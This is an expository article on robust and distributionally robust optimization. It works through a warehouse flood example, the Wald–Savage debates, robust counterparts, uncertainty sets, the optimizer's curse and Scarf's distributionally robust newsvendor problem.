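# Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization: Training and Deciding Against the Worst Case

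## What does it mean to optimize for the worst case?

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for making decisions before all the facts are known. The decision-maker specifies which values the unknown quantities may take, then looks for the decision with the best worst-case result over those values. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the unknown is a probability distribution, so the decision-maker specifies which distributions are possible and looks for the decision with the best average result under the least favourable of them. Both methods grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the many uses they now have in machine learning.

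A decision is whatever the decision-maker controls, such as the size of an order, the thickness of a beam or the settings of a statistical model. A state is one way the unknown quantities can turn out. The loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of a given decision is in a given state, and in many problems it is a cost. The uncertainty set is the specified set of values that the unknown quantities may take. The ambiguity set is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker considers possible.

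### Four objectives and one example

The owner of a riverside warehouse has to prepare for a season that will either stay dry or bring a flood. With sandbags (A), the total cost is 1 in a dry season and 10 in a flood. With a low barrier (B), it is 3 in a dry season and 8 in a flood. Moving the stock to higher ground (C) costs 7 either way. The best available forecast puts the probability of a flood at 0.2.

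| Decision | Cost if dry | Cost if flood | Average cost | Worst cost | Regret if dry | Regret if flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sandbags | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, low barrier | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, move the stock | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An owner who trusts the forecast and wants the lowest average cost buys sandbags, which gives an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. That choice can cost as much as 10, while moving the stock always costs 7, so an owner who wants the lowest possible worst cost moves the stock.

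Regret is the difference between a decision's cost in a given state and the cost of the best decision for that state. Sandbags are best in a dry season, so moving the stock then has a regret of 7 − 1 = 6. Moving the stock is best in a flood, so sandbags then have a regret of 10 − 7 = 3. The low barrier is never the best choice in hindsight, but its largest regret is 2, the lowest maximum among the three options.

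Here *x* is the decision, *z* is the state, ℓ(*x*, *z*) is the loss, *P* is a probability distribution over states, and E is the average under *P*.

| Objective | Formula | What the decision-maker must supply | Choice for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $\min_x \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,z)]$ | One distribution $P$ | A |
| Worst-case loss | $\min_x \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \ell(x,z)$ | An uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$ | C |
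| Worst expected loss | $\min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,z)]$ | An ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ | A, B or C, depending on $\mathcal{P}$ |
| Worst-case regret | $\min_x \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} [\ell(x,z) - \min_{x'} \ell(x',z)]$ | An uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$ | B |

The same costs therefore lead to three different decisions because the objectives rest on different assumptions, and arithmetic cannot settle which decision is right.

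The usual approach is to minimize average loss, and Kuhn and colleagues give two reasons to consider alternatives. First, nobody knows the distribution exactly, and the decision can be sensitive to errors in estimating it. Minimization makes these errors worse because the decision with the lowest estimated loss is often one whose loss the estimate happens to understate. Statisticians and economists have repeatedly encountered this effect and given it several names, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Second, calculating the average loss of even a single fixed decision can take an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

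Even so, machine learning mostly uses the average. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training data. In the table's terms, ERM takes *P* to be the distribution that gives each of the *n* training examples a weight of 1/*n*.

### The size of the set decides the answer

If the owner distrusts the forecast and will say only that the probability of a flood is at most some limit *u*, the ambiguity set contains every distribution that gives the flood a probability *q* between 0 and *u*. The average cost is 1 + 9*q* for sandbags, 3 + 5*q* for the barrier, and 7 for moving the stock. None of these falls as *q* rises, so the worst distribution in the set is the one with *q* = *u*.

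| Limit *u* on the flood's probability | A | B | C | Lowest worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | A and B tie |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | B and C tie |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | C |

Sandbags are the best choice when the limit *u* is below 0.5, the barrier is best between 0.5 and 0.8, and moving the stock is best above 0.8. At *u* = 1 the ambiguity set contains every distribution, including the one that makes the flood certain, so DRO becomes worst-case optimization. If the set contains only the forecast, DRO optimizes the average under that forecast. Other sets give problems between these two extremes, and choosing the set plays the same role as choosing a probability in ordinary decision-making. An owner who claims to be robust has therefore explained very little about the decision without specifying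 the set.

The example is easy because the same distribution happens to be the worst for all three decisions. An insurance policy (D) with a high premium and a large payout, costing 20 in a dry season and a net 1 in a flood, would have a different worst case. Its average cost is 20 − 19*q*, which is highest when a flood is impossible. In general, each decision has its own worst case, so the inner maximization, which finds the worst case for a fixed decision, has to be repeated for every decision under consideration.

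### A game in which the adversary moves second

The formulas with a minimum followed by a maximum can be read as a game. The decision-maker first commits to *x*. An adversary then sees *x* and picks the state or distribution in the set that maximizes the loss. A decision is good if its loss stays low against the adversary's best reply.

Moving second is always at least as good as moving first, because the second player has seen what the first did. An owner who could wait for the weather would have no regret, whereas any single option chosen in advance has a largest regret of at least 2. But waiting does not lower the worst cost in this example, because the adversary would choose a flood and the owner would still move the stock and pay 7.

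The owner can recover part of the disadvantage by drawing lots, with a probability of 1/4 for sandbags and 3/4 for the barrier. The expected regret is then 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 if the season is dry and 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 if there is a flood, which is better than the maximum of 2 with the barrier alone. This works only if the adversary has to act without seeing the draw, so any claim about a randomized defence depends on what the adversary can observe. An adversary who sees the draw answers sandbags with a flood and the barrier with a dry season, which raises the expected regret to 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.25, worse than with the barrier alone.

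The adversary need not exist. The weather does not respond to the owner's decision, but the owner can imagine an adversary in order to plan cautiously for the worst season. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound, so the cost will be at most 7 if the true state belongs to the set. The bound does not apply to events the owner left out of the set, such as a fire.

In other problems the opponent is real, as in the well-known case of attacks on neural networks. A neural network is a function made of many layers of simple numerical operations, whose output depends on many adjustable values called weights. Gradient training repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Like the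 second player in the game, the attacker can examine the model and search for a failure. Adversarial training replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each training input. The formula looks like the one for the warehouse, but here an attacker is trying to cause the largest loss and can also try alterations outside the stated set.

### Wald, Savage and Soyster

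The statistician Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into modern decision theory. He outlined it in 1939, connected it with game theory in 1945 and gave the full account in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). In his problem, the true distribution is unknown, and the statistician knows only that it belongs to a given class. The statistician picks a rule for turning observations into actions. Under each distribution in the class, the rule has a risk, which is its expected loss including the cost of making the observations. A minimax solution is a rule whose largest risk is as small as possible. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the same principle maximin. Wald's class would now be called an ambiguity set, so his problem is already close to DRO.

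Wald described the problem as a game between the experimenter and Nature, who chooses the distribution. He conceded that Nature can hardly wish to do harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if she did. In his version neither player knows the other's choice, and both may randomize. He also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is the best solution on average for someone who holds one particular belief about the unknown distribution, which he called the least favourable one. In the warehouse example, moving the stock is the right choice on average for anyone who puts the probability of a flood above 0.8. A person who follows the worst-case rule acts as if they held such a belief, whether or not they would endorse it.

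Leonard Savage accepted Wald's minimax idea but rejected the quantity Wald applied it to. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage objected in 1951 that minimizing the largest cost was ultra-pessimistic and that nobody had ever seriously justified it. He proposed minimizing the largest regret instead. He called this quantity loss and avoided the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion" and liable to suggest that people always find out what they missed.

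Savage's best argument concerns evidence. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he imagines a person with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it costs 10 in injuries if it is defective and brings a gain of 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and only one defective ladder in a hundred. (The error rate is added here for illustration.) If the ladder is defective, someone who uses it whenever it passes has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. That exceeds 1, so a person who minimizes the largest expected cost replaces the ladder whatever the test result, and would do so with any imperfect test. Minimizing the largest regret instead favors relying on the test, which carries an expected regret of at most 0.09, while replacing a sound ladder carries a regret of 2. A rule that makes evidence worthless is a poor rule for statisticians,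 and Savage's example is hard to answer on its own terms, although a smaller ambiguity set would also fix the problem.

One problem with minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the warehouse owner is also offered insurance policy D, which costs 20 without a flood and 1 with one. The best possible cost in a flood drops from 7 to 1, and the largest regrets become 9 for sandbags, 7 for the barrier and 6 for moving the stock. The owner, who was going to build the barrier, now moves the stock, even though D has a largest regret of 19 and would not be chosen. Giocoli reports that many critics called this paradoxical. Savage replied that it makes sense for a group whose members disagree about the probabilities, since a new option that some of them favour may well shift the compromise. That defence does little for a single owner.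 In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied the competing criteria more systematically through the axioms they satisfy.

Both versions also ignore what people know about likelihoods. Savage's example is an even-money bet on whether petrol engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under the regret criterion, a person would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost any reader of the book's first edition, in 1954, would gladly have bet against obsolescence. Savage concluded that the rule could not be defended unconditionally, but he found it acceptable when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what the alternatives could lose in states that are not far-fetched. By that test the warehouse is a weak case for the rule, since the barrier's largest regret of 2 is not much better than the sandbags' 3. By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory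 of statistics an acknowledged failure.

The worst case returned in operations research in 1973, when Allen Soyster proposed dropping the probabilities, describing the unknown quantities by a set, and judging a decision by its worst result over that set. This is the worst-case objective in the table, and Kuhn and colleagues credit him with introducing it to avoid both the unknown distribution and averages that take a lot of computation. Little came of it until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others revived and extended the idea. Part of the difficulty was that a robust decision has to hold up against every member of the uncertainty set, which usually has infinitely many, and a computer can check only finitely many.

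## How is a robust problem solved, and what does the protection cost?

Robust optimization became practical once researchers could replace an infinite list of constraints with a short one. A linear constraint shows how this works. Suppose a lorry can carry a total weight of *b*, and a planner chooses the amounts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of *n* goods to put on it. The weight of each good is uncertain and depends on unknown factors *z*, which can take any value in an uncertainty set 𝒵. The planner wants a load that stays within the limit in every case:

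$$(a + Pz)^\top x \le b \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

Here *a* lists the nominal weights, which are the planner's best estimates, and the matrix *P* describes how much each factor shifts each weight. Each value of *z* produces one ordinary constraint.

The nominal problem treats the estimates in *a* as exact. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, replace it with the robust counterpart, in which the constraints hold for every member of the set. The worst-case objective from the warehouse example also fits this form. The planner adds a variable *t*, requires ℓ(*x*, *z*) ≤ *t* for every *z*, and minimizes *t*.

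### Three steps to a finite problem

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, derive the robust counterpart in three steps. Their example is a polyhedral set, a region with flat faces. The inequalities *Dz* + *q* ≥ 0 describe the faces, with one row of *D* and one entry of *q* for each. The derivation below assumes that the set is bounded.

**Write the worst case as an inner maximization.** A load is within the limit for every *z* exactly when it is within the limit for the worst *z*:

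$$a^\top x + \max_{z:\,Dz+q\ge 0} (P^\top x)^\top z \le b$$

There is now only one constraint, but it still contains a maximization.

**Replace the maximum with its dual.** For a fixed load, the inner maximization is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. Every linear program has a partner problem, its dual, and here the dual is a minimization over a new list of numbers *w*:

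$$\min_{w} \{\, q^\top w : D^\top w = -P^\top x,\; w \ge 0 \,\}$$

Any *w* that satisfies these conditions gives an upper limit, *q*ᵀ*w*, on the extra weight. The conditions make the extra weight (*P*ᵀ*x*)ᵀ*z* equal to −*w*ᵀ*Dz*, which is at most *q*ᵀ*w* for every *z* in the set because *Dz* ≥ −*q* and *w* ≥ 0. By strong duality, the smallest of these upper limits equals the true maximum, so the replacement is exact.

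**Drop the minimum.** The constraint now requires the smallest upper limit to fit within the remaining capacity. If any *w* gives a limit that fits, the smallest limit fits too, so the solver only has to find one suitable *w* while it chooses the load:

$$a^\top x + q^\top w \le b, \qquad D^\top w = -P^\top x, \qquad w \ge 0$$

These are finitely many linear constraints on *x* and *w*, and ordinary software can solve them. The second step is essential because if the planner dropped the maximum from the first formula instead, the solver could pick a convenient *z* and ignore the other values. The *w* in the solution is also a certificate, a proof that no member of the set overloads the lorry, which can be checked with a few multiplications.

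### Adding violated scenarios one at a time

Another method, which Gorissen and colleagues call the adversarial approach, keeps the constraint in its original form. The solver starts with a short list of scenarios, often just the nominal one, and finds the best decision for that list. It then searches the full set for the scenario that most violates the constraint under that decision. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and solves again.

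A planner wants to load as many units as possible of two goods onto a lorry that can carry a weight of 12. Each good weighs 1 per unit, but at most one of them may turn out to be twice as heavy.

| Round | Scenarios on the list | Best load for that list | Worst weight of that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominal | 12 and 0 | 24 |
| 2 | Nominal; first good heavy | 0 and 12 | 24 |
| 3 | Nominal; first good heavy; second good heavy | 4 and 4 | 12 |

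The third load stays within the limit in every scenario, so the solver stops. This load is also the best robust one. It is the best load for part of the scenario list, and adding the remaining scenarios can only rule loads out, so no robust load can be better. The protection reduces the load from 12 units to 8.

Gorissen and colleagues report that this method often finishes in a few rounds and can be faster than the dual, even for polyhedral sets. It also preserves the problem's structure, because every constraint it adds has the same form as the original. But if the search misses the worst scenario, the solver may stop too early with a load that only appears robust.

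### Box, ellipsoid and budget

Most of the basic theory concerns three sets. To simplify the table, let *v* = *P*ᵀ*x*, so that *v*ᵢ is the weight the load gains when factor *z*ᵢ rises by 1.

| Set | Permitted values of *z* | Robust counterpart | Problem class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every $z_i$ between −1 and 1 | $a^\top x + \sum_i \lvert v_i \rvert \le b$ | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | $\sum_i z_i^2 \le \Omega^2$ | $a^\top x + \Omega \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2} \le b$ | Second-order cone program |
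| Budget | Every $z_i$ between −1 and 1, and $\sum_i \lvert z_i \rvert \le \Gamma$ | $a^\top x + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_i p_i \le b$, with $\lambda + p_i \ge \lvert v_i \rvert$ and $\lambda, p_i \ge 0$ | Linear program |

The box lets every factor take its worst value at once, as Soyster's 1973 model does. The ellipsoid excludes cases where too many factors are extreme together, and its counterpart belongs to a class of problems whose constraints can limit the length of a vector. Solvers handle that class well, though linear programs are easier. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budgeted set. Its worst case is the sum of the Γ largest values of |*v*ᵢ| when Γ is a whole number.

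A budgeted set with 100 factors and a budget of 30 has about 3 × 10³⁴ corners, and the worst case is always at one of them. The dual replaces these corners with 101 extra variables and 100 constraints that link those variables to the load. The counterpart's constraints remain linear even when the planner must take each item whole or leave it, so the planner can keep using software for linear problems with whole-number decisions.

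Linear constraints stay tractable for nearly every uncertainty set of practical interest, meaning that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows at most polynomially with its size. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) surveys the cases where tractability is lost. A convex quadratic constraint remains tractable if the set is a single ellipsoid, but it becomes NP-hard if the set is a polyhedron or an intersection of several ellipsoids. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

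The type of constraint affects how hard a robust problem is to solve. With a box and a linear constraint, the sign of each *v*ᵢ determines the worst value of its factor, whatever values the others take. With a quadratic constraint the factors interact, and a box with 100 factors has about 10³⁰ corners that could be the worst case. Semidefinite constraints, which require a matrix that depends on the decision to have no negative eigenvalues, become NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid. They stay tractable if the planner can list a manageable number of scenarios whose mixtures make up the whole set, because imposing the constraint once for each scenario is then enough.

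A small change can make a problem with discrete choices hard to solve. Finding the shortest route through a network is easy, but Bertsimas and colleagues cite a proof that, with two scenarios for the link lengths, finding the route that minimizes the longer of its two possible lengths is NP-hard. The problem is easier if a budget limits the uncertainty instead, so that at most Γ of the *n* links can get longer. The planner can then find the robust route by solving at most *n* + 1 ordinary shortest-path problems.

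When the exact counterpart is too hard to solve, the usual approach is a relaxation, which replaces the inner maximization with an easier one, usually over a larger set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, measure how cautious this makes the solution. Every decision the relaxation accepts is robust, and every decision it rejects would fail if the uncertainty grew by a factor α. For quadratic constraints with a box, α is at most π/2, or about 1.57. For intersections of ellipsoids, it stays below 6.1 even for extremely large problems. Planners seldom know the size of the uncertainty to within a factor of 1.5, so a factor of 1.57 is a small loss, but a factor of 6 may not be.

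### One hundred uncertain weights

Suppose the planner loads one unit of each of 100 goods. Each unit has a nominal weight of 1 and can deviate by up to 0.1 in either direction, so every *v*ᵢ is 0.1. The planner must work out how much capacity the lorry needs.

| Set | Extra capacity | Capacity needed | Chance of overload if deviations are independent and symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0 | 100 | Up to 50% |
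| Box | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 110 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 | 3 × 0.1 × √100 = 3 | 103 | At most 1.1% |
| Budget, Γ = 30 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 103 | At most 1.1% |

Both 1.1% figures are exp(−4.5). The bound is exp(−Ω²/2) for the ellipsoid and exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)) for the budget, where *n* is the number of uncertain weights. With a budget of 30, the bound holds even if all 100 weights, not just 30, differ from their nominal values, because independent errors mostly cancel.

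The bounds are loose. Even if every weight is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the total exceeds 103 only about 0.09% of the time. If the deviations are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance is less than one in a million.

The ellipsoid's advantage over the box increases with the number of goods, *n*, because the ellipsoid's margin grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, while the box's grows in proportion to *n*. With 10,000 goods, the box requires 11,000 and the ellipsoid 10,030.

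All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the same miscalibrated scale weighed every good, so that all 100 weights are off by the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. Each weight has the same distribution as before, but the total now exceeds 103 in 35% of cases. If the scale is always off by the full 0.1, and is equally likely to read high or low, the total exceeds 103 in 50% of cases.

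If each weight is either 0.9 or 1.1, even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises the standard deviation of the total from 1 to 3.3. The margin of 3, which covered three standard deviations when the errors were independent, then covers less than one.

A planner who knows the correlations can build them into the set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski derive an ellipsoid from the covariance matrix, which records how the uncertain quantities vary together. The margin is then Ω times the standard deviation of the total. With the correlation of 0.1 and Ω = 3, the required capacity rises to 109.9, almost the capacity required for the box.

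The probability guarantee also weakens when the planner knows only the mean and the covariance. Bertsimas and colleagues give a bound of 1/(1 + Δ²) for that case, where Δ is the radius of the ellipsoid. At a radius of 3, the bound is 10% instead of 1.1%, and lowering it to 1.1% requires a radius of about 9.4.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore recommend the small ellipsoid only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and rarely extreme. The box requires only that each deviation stay within its limits.

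### What robust solutions have cost

The best-known evidence that nominal solutions can be fragile comes from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs for testing solvers. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 of these problems. Nobody had recorded which numbers were uncertain, so they judged by appearance. They treated a coefficient such as 8.598819 as a measurement that might be slightly wrong, but treated the coefficients of equality constraints, and simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100, as exact.

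They then solved each problem with commercial software and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side.

One constraint in the problem PILOT4 required a sum to be at least 23.39, and a worst-case change of 0.01% in its uncertain terms made the sum fall short by 450% of that number, or about 105. For so small a change to have this effect, the absolute values of those terms must add up to at least a million, and the terms must cancel almost perfectly at the nominal solution.

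The researchers then computed robust solutions for the fragile problems using both boxes and ellipsoids, which gave similar results. Even protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the first test, never worsened the objective by more than 1%. A likely explanation is that these problems have many nearly optimal solutions, some of which do not depend on large terms cancelling.

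The study is strong evidence that fragility occurs in practice and can be fixed with little loss in objective value. It is weaker evidence of how common fragility is, because the researchers had to guess which coefficients were uncertain, and 77 of the problems showed no violation above the 50% threshold.

Robustness reduced nominal performance more in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's antenna example. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The signal must be almost uniform within a narrow range of directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. The table gives the strongest unwanted signal for three designs when the amplifier settings have small random errors. The ranges come from 100 random draws.

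| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

The ellipsoidal design is more than three times worse than the nominal one if both are built without error. But nobody can build an amplifier that precisely, and the nominal design is useless with an error of 0.1%. Both robust designs allowed for errors of only 0.1% but also performed well with errors of 2%.

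In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim measure how much each level of protection reduces the optimal value. Their main example is a knapsack problem in which the planner chooses from 200 items to maximize total value within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item's weight may deviate by up to 10% in either direction. If the planner ignores the uncertainty, the best value is 5,592. Protecting against every item being at its maximum weight reduces this by 5.5%, to 5,283. An uncertainty budget of about 37 reduces it by only 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.57%.

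That figure comes from a sharper bound than the exponential one used for the lorry, which would give only about 3% for the same budget. Both bounds assume independent and symmetric deviations, so a miscalibrated scale would invalidate this guarantee too.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Robust optimization is often criticized for sacrificing good results in ordinary cases to prepare for a combination of events that will almost never happen. This criticism is fair when the uncertainty set is a box and the errors are independent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wrote that the box model looks "too conservative" for random errors, because the coefficients are very unlikely to take their most dangerous values together.

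The standard response is to use a smaller set, such as an ellipsoid or a budget set. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on a portfolio problem in which an investor divides money among ten assets and wants a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. When the distribution of returns is known, an exact method can find the best compromise, but the problem is NP-hard. Using 300 months of past returns, they solved it exactly for eight target returns and compared the results with the solutions to 600 robust problems built on three kinds of set.

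The eight exact problems took about 5.2 hours in total, and the 600 robust ones took under ten minutes. The ellipsoid and another set that averages the worst recorded months gave solutions close to the exact ones, which reduced the probability of loss by at most 2 to 3 percentage points. The budgeted set gave noticeably more cautious solutions.

The researchers then altered every recorded return by a random amount of up to 2%. Caution had looked wasteful on the original data, but at least one robust approach now beat the exact solution at every target return. The budgeted set barely changed. This was a single random trial on one set of assets, though Bertsimas and colleagues call such results typical.

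Part of the pessimism comes from the common mistake of making the set too large. A planner who wants a constraint to hold 99% of the time may choose a set that contains the true values 99% of the time. This is far more protection than necessary, because many values outside the set also satisfy the constraint.

Take ten independent factors that follow the standard normal distribution. A ball that contains them 99% of the time has a radius of about 4.8, but a radius of 2.33 is enough for a single linear constraint to hold 99% of the time. Even a ball that contains the true values only half the time, with a radius of about 3.06, makes the constraint hold about 99.9% of the time. (Gorissen and colleagues, who describe this mistake, give a violation probability of 7 × 10⁻²¹ for the last case, but they appear to have used the squared radius, 9.3, where the radius belongs.)

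A worst-case solution can also be wasteful without providing extra protection. If the warehouse owner had another option that cost 2 in a dry season and 7 in a flood, the worst-case rule would rank it equal to moving the stock, which costs 7 either way. The new option is never worse and saves 5 in a dry season. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy that Iancu and Trichakis proposed in 2014. The planner first finds the best worst-case value, then solves a second problem that improves the result in the nominal case while keeping that worst-case value.

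Planners can also build the set from historical data. Gorissen and colleagues describe methods that use statistical tests to decide which values belong in it, and some of these do not require independent errors. Related methods build the ambiguity sets that DRO needs. Data-based sets avoid arbitrary limits such as "10% either way", but they depend on the future resembling the records. A set based on the central limit theorem constrains only the sum of the errors, so one error can be arbitrarily large if another offsets it. The planner may need to add a box to rule that out.

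The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi proposed in 2005, replaces the uncertainty set with *N* scenarios, which the planner draws at random or takes from past observations. The decision must satisfy the constraint in all of them.

In the lorry example, this means recording the total weight of *N* past loads and setting the capacity to the largest. Let *c* be the capacity that a new load exceeds with probability ε. The largest of the *N* totals falls below *c* only if all of them do, which happens with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε = 1% and *N* = 1,375, this probability is at most one in a million. The planner can then be almost certain that a new load will exceed the chosen capacity no more than 1% of the time.

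Campi and Garatti proved the general version in 2008. It applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted and costs no more than the same mixture of their two costs. Let *d* be the number of decision variables and *V* the probability that a new scenario violates the constraints at the computed decision. Then

$$\Pr(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

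With one variable, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as in the lorry example. The bound is exact for a class of convex problems, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. More decision variables require more scenarios. With 100 variables, about 22,800 scenarios are enough for the same 1% level and one-in-a-million risk. If the decision is still too expensive, the planner can discard some of the worst scenarios and calculate how much this weakens the guarantee.

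The formula works for any distribution, even one the planner does not know. Each sampled load includes all 100 weights together, so the data reflect any correlations between them. But the samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as future loads. If the planner takes all 1,375 measurements on one day with the same miscalibrated scale, they amount to a single observation of the scale's error. The guarantee also does not limit how bad the remaining 1% of cases can be, and an opponent who could choose the weights would choose one of those.

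## What if the probabilities themselves are unknown?

A planner who estimates a probability distribution from past records and then optimizes the average outcome is exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick decisions that look better than they are because of errors in the estimate.

### Why the best-looking decision disappoints

In an example from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a manager chooses among three projects that are all truly worth 0. The estimate of each project's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

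The effect persists when the projects differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time but is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* reported that disappointment as only 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. Adding options increases the disappointment. With 100 equally good projects, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.

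The same happens with costs. Let *c*(*x*) be the true expected cost of decision *x*, let *ĉ*(*x*) be an estimate that is right on average for each fixed decision, and let *x̂* be the decision with the lowest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_x \hat c(x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x c(x) \;\le\; c(\hat x)$$

The first inequality holds because the lowest estimate is never above the estimate for the truly best decision, and that estimate is right on average. The second holds because no decision costs less than the best one. On average, the planner's forecast is therefore below even the best achievable cost. More data shrinks the gap, but according to *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability that the forecast is too optimistic does not fall to zero.

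The decision may still be a good one. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the naive calculation's main error is to overestimate how well the decision will turn out. That error matters most when the forecast determines whether to go ahead.

Worst-case optimization doesn't use probabilities, but it also ignores most of the information in past data. Suppose a shop buys a product for 2 per unit before it knows the demand, sells it for 10, and has to throw away whatever is left. If demand could be zero, the worst result of ordering *q* units is a loss of 2*q*, so the worst-case optimal order is zero. Ten years of strong sales would not change this unless the owner removed zero from the uncertainty set.

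### Scarf's order

Herbert Scarf studied this shop's problem, known as the newsvendor problem, in 1958, and Kuhn and colleagues note that he is commonly credited with pioneering DRO. He assumed that the shop knows only the mean and variance of the demand distribution. Let the mean be 100 and the standard deviation 30.

Sales equal demand *d* minus unmet demand, so the expected profit from ordering *q* units is

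$$10\,\mathbb{E}[\min(d,q)] - 2q \;=\; 1000 - 2q - 10\,\mathbb{E}[\max(d-q,\,0)]$$

Only the expected unmet demand depends on the shape of the distribution. The positive part of any number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(d-q,0)] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}|d-q| - (q-100)\big)$$

The average of an absolute value is at most the square root of the average square. Here the average square of *d* − *q* is 900 + (*q* − 100)², whatever the distribution, so

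$$\mathbb{E}[\max(d-q,0)] \le \tfrac12\big(s - (q-100)\big), \qquad s = \sqrt{900 + (q-100)^2}$$

The shop's expected profit is therefore at least 1000 − 2*q* − 5(*s* − *q* + 100). This bound is highest when (*q* − 100)/*s* = 0.6, which gives *s* = 37.5 and *q* = 122.5. The guaranteed expected profit is then 1000 − 245 − 75 = 680. An owner who knew the demand in advance would average 800.

The bound is exact if demand always differs from the order by 37.5. Demand is then either 85 or 160, and the mean of 100 requires probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which also give the right variance. Under this distribution, each extra unit between 85 and 160 costs 2 and sells for 10 with probability 0.2, so it breaks even on average. Every order in that range therefore earns 680 on average, and no order earns more, so the shop cannot guarantee an average profit above 680.

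The worst distribution depends on how many units the shop orders. If it ordered 100, the worst case would be a demand of 70 or 130 with equal probability, and the expected profit would be 650.

For a general mean μ, standard deviation σ and margin η, where η is the share of the price left after paying the unit cost, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give Scarf's order as

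$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}} \quad\text{if } \eta > \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

Below that threshold, the shop should order nothing.

Critics object that no real product has a demand of exactly 85 or 160. Das and colleagues answer that the order quantity matters more than the distribution used to derive it. The table compares Scarf's order quantity with the best one for normally distributed demand, both at the original unit cost and for a much cheaper product.

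| Unit cost | Rule | Order | Expected profit if demand is normal | Guaranteed expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Normal | 125.2 | 716.0 | 679.7 |
| 2.00 | Scarf | 122.5 | 715.7 | 680.0 |
| 0.10 | Normal | 169.8 | 982.0 | 952.1 |
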